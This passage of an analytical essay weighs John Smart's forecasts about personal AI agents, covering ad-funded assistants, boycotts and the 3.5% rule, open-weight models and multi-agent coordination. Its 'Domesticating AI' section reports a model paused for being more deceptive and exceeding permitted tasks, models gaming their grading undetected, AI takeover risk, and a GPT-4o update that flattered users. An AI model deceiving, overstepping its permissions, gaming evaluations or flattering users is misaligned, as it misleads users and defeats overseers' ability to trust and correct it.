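People tried this within the five years Smart forecast. After Roman Mazurenko died in Moscow in 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda trained a chatbot on his text messages. The American journalist James Vlahos recorded his dying father's memories and used them to build a "Dadbot", which he finished around the time his father died in 2017. Companies now sell similar services, though people still visit tombstones. Bassett (2025), writing about the digital afterlife, asks whether these "algorithmic ghosts" are a new form of life or only simulate one, and whether they are honest.

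*The Copy and the Guru* (2026) raises an objection that also applies to living people. It attacks the trade in digital twins of well-known thinkers, calls the twin "a monument to a self that stopped growing", and argues that only someone who has given up doing things for talking about them is finished enough to copy. Smart's design has an answer while the user is alive, because the user keeps correcting the agent and it changes along with them. In his 2026 essay, Smart even expects people to archive the parts of themselves they no longer need.

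After the user dies, other people correct the agent instead. A child who talks to a parent's digital twin will praise some answers and object to others, and an agent built to learn from feedback will gradually start to answer the way the child would like the parent to answer.

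## What personal AIs would do for society

Smart makes his largest claims about what will happen once millions of people have such agents. In his 2026 essay, he divides AI systems into top-down AIs (TAIs), the large centralised systems that companies, laboratories and governments run, and personal AIs (PAIs), which people control themselves. He wants both, because he thinks TAIs will keep society stable while PAIs and other small, local systems supply most of the new ideas.

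### Who the agent works for

Smart expects a personal AI to guide its user better than marketers can. On The Futurists, he said it might introduce its user to half a dozen strangers who want to start the same business. In January 2025, he said that neither marketers nor the state should have direct access to the AI's data, except under a subpoena.

The effects on society depend largely on who pays for the agent. A November 2023 essay from Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, predicted that most people would choose free or cheap assistants with commercial sponsors, and that these would mainly serve the company behind them. An assistant supplied by an employer might help a worker concentrate while nudging them to work late and stay out of the union. The company would learn from every conversation which phrases and tones persuade people best. Certified independent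 assistants might exist for the few who could afford them.

OpenAI's business in 2026 looks a lot like this. The company began showing ads in ChatGPT in February. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and helping to pay for the free version, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gave totals of 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and 1.2 billion weekly users. At August's rate, the ads bring in less than a dollar a year per user, so the company has good reason to want more ad revenue.

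OpenAI chooses ChatGPT's ads separately from its answers. One system writes the reply while another turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads and uses a language model to nominate candidates (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). The ad system also runs auctions (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). The separation should make it harder for an advertiser to influence the answer, but the ad system still processes the conversation and can infer, for example, that someone who asks how to sleep better sleeps badly.

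In September OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents". Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes how a user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. This is nearly the reverse of Smart's idea, since the agent is just as easy to talk to but works for the seller rather than the user.

OpenAI also sells an agent that acts for the buyer. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and asks for a refund once the user approves. Dots come with paid plans, so people who pay OpenAI get something fairly close to Smart's agent, while advertising supports the version for everyone else, much as the 2023 essay predicted.

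Meta relies on advertising far more heavily. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in the European Union or Britain.

None of this shows that an assistant has given anyone worse advice to please an advertiser, but users would find it very hard to tell if one had. Smart trusts competition to fix this. He expects all the leading platforms to give users more control this decade because they will lose customers otherwise. Whitt (2021), a writer whose later book Smart recommends, would rely on the law as well. Whitt proposed personal AIs that represent people in their dealings with the "Institutional AIs" of companies and governments, along with "digital fiduciaries" to help people manage their online lives. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to put the client first.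 If that duty covered personal AIs, a company could host one on its own computers and still have to answer to the user in court.

### Votes, boycotts and the 3.5% rule

Smart's early writing on politics was hopeful but cautious. In his note for the 2015 conference, he expected that voting advice from agents would lead to more ballot initiatives and mass actions, and added that governments might pass laws to prevent "mobocracy", or rule by the crowd. On the podcast, he also warned that people might use their agents to retreat further into filter bubbles, where they hear only from those who agree with them.

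His 2026 essay is much less cautious. Smart credits the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Mark Lichbach with showing that no government has withstood a nonviolent movement that mobilised 3.5% of the population. He thinks people could reach that threshold through their PAIs, without marching. If 3.5% told their PAIs to boycott a corrupt company, send a regulator valid legal arguments or flag a biased news source, he expects the powerful would probably have to change.

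Chenoweth's original claim was narrower. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan had collected data on violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or free a territory from its rule. Lichbach had separately suggested that no government could survive a challenge from 5% of its people. Chenoweth checked this against the data and reported in a 2013 talk that no campaign had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people.

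In a 2020 paper, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth named exceptions to the rule, including the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011, which drew more than 6% of the population and still failed. Chenoweth also cautioned that the rule describes past campaigns and doesn't guarantee that future ones will succeed. Few movements have reached 3.5% of the population, and those that did probably had many more sympathisers who stayed at home. A campaign that aimed only for the number might reach it without that wider support.

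The rule applies poorly to letters written by software. People who march give up their time and may go to jail, so a government learns how strongly they feel. Soldiers may also refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. An agent can write to a regulator while its user sleeps, and the regulator will know that. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million public comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had generated 7.7 million of them. PAIs would send real people's opinions, but an office that receives millions of well-argued letters overnight will probably use software to read them and may give each one very little weight.

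Boycotts should work better with personal AIs, because a company loses the sale whether a person or an agent decides against it. Most boycotts fade when people get busy and forget, which an agent wouldn't do. But 3.5% is not a special threshold for boycotts. A shop that loses 3.5% of its customers loses roughly 3.5% of its sales, and it might not attribute so small a drop to the boycott.

If any 3.5% of the population could force a change, one country could have 28 such groups, many of them wanting opposite things. Smart doesn't explain in his essay who would settle their disputes, as elections do now.

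### Many small AIs against a few large ones

Smart writes that when a TAI tries to take too much power, millions of PAIs will resist it. When a PAI acts maliciously, the TAIs' much greater computing power will help to detect and stop it. He considers this permanent conflict healthy and compares it to the immune system, in which no single cell is in charge.

Smart bases this on what he calls the 95/5 rule. He estimates that in any healthy complex system, about 95% of what one sees is local and unpredictable, and about 5% is predictable and controlled from the top. On the podcast, he gave the example that about 5% of genes keep a growing body on course, while others produce variety.

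It's hard to know how to test this because Smart doesn't specify whether to count decisions, money, computing power or something else, and anyone can call a system with too much central control unhealthy. The 5% may also matter more than the other 95%. Smart calls it "critical", and a government employs only a small share of its country's people.

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five AI developers with the most computing power together had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. That share is smaller than the news might suggest, but far above 5%. The rest doesn't belong to individuals either, since much of it serves cloud customers or selects posts for social media feeds. OpenAI's computing power has also roughly quadrupled each year, while the world total has tripled. As an illustration, Epoch AI calculates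 that two companies that together started with a fifth of the total and grew at those rates would have about 80% within five years.

Smart cites Epoch AI as evidence of the opposite trend, reporting its estimate that decentralised computing, led by small local and personal models, is growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the large central platforms. He also reports a projection that locally controlled AI will be more capable than centralised AI by 2031. These figures match Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), but that article is about projects in which many data centres or volunteers pool their computers over the internet to train one model. It contains no forecast about AI on people's own devices. The largest pooled projects have used about a thousandth of the computing that went into the leading models. If both growth rates continued, the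 gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years, which is presumably where 2031 comes from. Epoch AI thinks these projects are unlikely to catch up this decade.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are better evidence for Smart. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked when a closed model on public sale had first matched the scores of the best open models. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Epoch AI also found that a single gaming graphics card can run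 models that match the best of six to twelve months earlier, though the lag in everyday use may be longer.

An agent a few months behind the best can still compare prices and write a good complaint. It might do badly in a direct contest, such as defending its user's accounts against a stronger system. Raschka notes that the labs may have had equally good private models earlier. People can run open models such as Kimi and Ergo because Moonshot and Amazon chose to publish them, and either company could keep its next model private. Ergo has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far too many for an ordinary home computer.

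Another question is whether millions of agents could work together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) set up tasks in which several users needed the same limited resource. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for checking code, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups of people shared a food order or a booking. Either each user had an agent that could message the other agents, or a single coordinator served everybody. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good, and the others are percentages of the best possible result.

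| Task | Model | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Code queue | Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| Code queue | Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the food order and booking tasks, the coordinator respected one user's particular request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Agents often placed the order before seeing the message about it. In the budget task, many agents did nothing, especially in larger groups. Among Sonnet 5's agents, 66% took some action in groups of four but only 10% did in groups of sixteen, and the boycotts Smart forecasts would need groups of millions.

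The comparison is a little unfair to Smart, because the coordinator in these tests was trying to help everyone, and he wants PAIs as protection against central systems that don't try to. The loss from having separate agents was also often fixable. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic agents clearer instructions, the Opus 5 teams rose to 95.3%, well above the coordinator. This fits Smart's idea that a mostly free system needs a small amount of central control. But somebody has to write the rules and get every agent to follow them, which is much easier in a laboratory than among agents from rival companies.

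### Domesticating AI

Smart also bases his argument about safety on biology. He writes that people are domesticating AI as they once domesticated animals, by keeping the systems that live well with humans and retiring the ones they can't fix. He argues that this doesn't depend on companies being kind, because nobody has a use for an AI that makes things up or goes rogue. He also expects AIs to audit each other for bias and hidden deception.

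In September 2026, OpenAI carried out the kind of selection Smart describes on a model that the public could not yet use. It paused work on GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of safety concerns, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Expands Agentic One Dot At A Time* (2026). Reuters reported that the model had fallen short in the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

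Selection only works on faults that people can see, though. A farmer can see which dog bites, and the dog doesn't recognize a test and behave better during it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading, Forbes Australia reported. If so, developers would retire the models they catch cheating and keep those that cheat undetected. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

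METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, was less alarmed. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their makers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. The risk could therefore rise as the models become more capable. METR was also not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

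Users don't reliably choose the safer model either. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that made it flatter users, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. When the company replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users protested that it brought the model back within days. People have bred animals for looks and companionship in ways that harmed the animals' health, and they may well choose pleasant AIs that weaken their own judgement.

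### The adaptation curve

Smart's answer to many of these problems is that AI is still young. On The Futurists he described what he calls the adaptation curve. He said the first generation of a technology is always dehumanising, the second usually is too, and the third, "with luck and good design", can leave people better off. In the 2026 essay he limits this claim to "many technologies". He has applied the idea to cities, factories, calculators and social networks. He also says the first video games isolated children in basements, the second generation let them talk to their team-mates, and a third might teach them to run a city or trade shares.

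Smart expects the low part of the curve to be unpleasant. In January 2025 he feared that most people would keep giving up "agency, creativity, decision-making and other vital skills" to primitive AIs, while a growing minority used the same tools to learn more and get more done. He thought the divide between these "lean back" and "lean forward" users would widen for at least a decade.

An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), supports part of this. They gave maths students at a Turkish high school one of two chatbots built on GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better on practice problems, but after losing access to it they scored 17% worse in an exam than students who had never had a chatbot. The second chatbot gave hints designed by teachers instead of whole answers, and it largely avoided the harm. So Smart has reason to worry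 about lost skills and to trust in better design. But the better design was available at the same time as the harmful one, so it didn't have to wait for a third generation.

Smart's advice to users is mostly about how to be among the people who lean forward. He tells them to use AI regularly in small doses, to ask it for the strongest argument against what they already believe, and to prefer tutors that answer a question with another question. He also advises them to choose companies that are open about their work and take the welfare of AI systems seriously, and to raise their own PAIs as they would raise children. His rule of consulting two competing AIs before a critical decision helps only if they make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. If both learned the same error from the same web pages, their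 agreement will make the user more confident in a wrong answer.

The curve is hard to refute as Smart states it. He doesn't define a generation, so a harmful technology can always be said to be in its first or second, and if it never improves, its failure can be blamed on bad luck or bad design. Slot machines are a fairly good counterexample. They went from mechanical reels to electronic ones and then to video screens, and each time the designers, who were working for the casinos, used their better tools to make it easier for people to play faster and for longer.

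For a fair test, researchers would have to define the third generation of personal AIs in advance. They could then apply Smart's standard for a good AI tutor, which is that people are stronger when they turn it off. He expects people to be much better equipped by the mid-2030s. Researchers could take the most popular agents away from long-time users for a few weeks and see how well they manage their money or judge a political argument, compared with similar people who had seldom used an agent. If the long-time users did worse, and had done no better with each new generation of agents, the curve would be wrong about AI.
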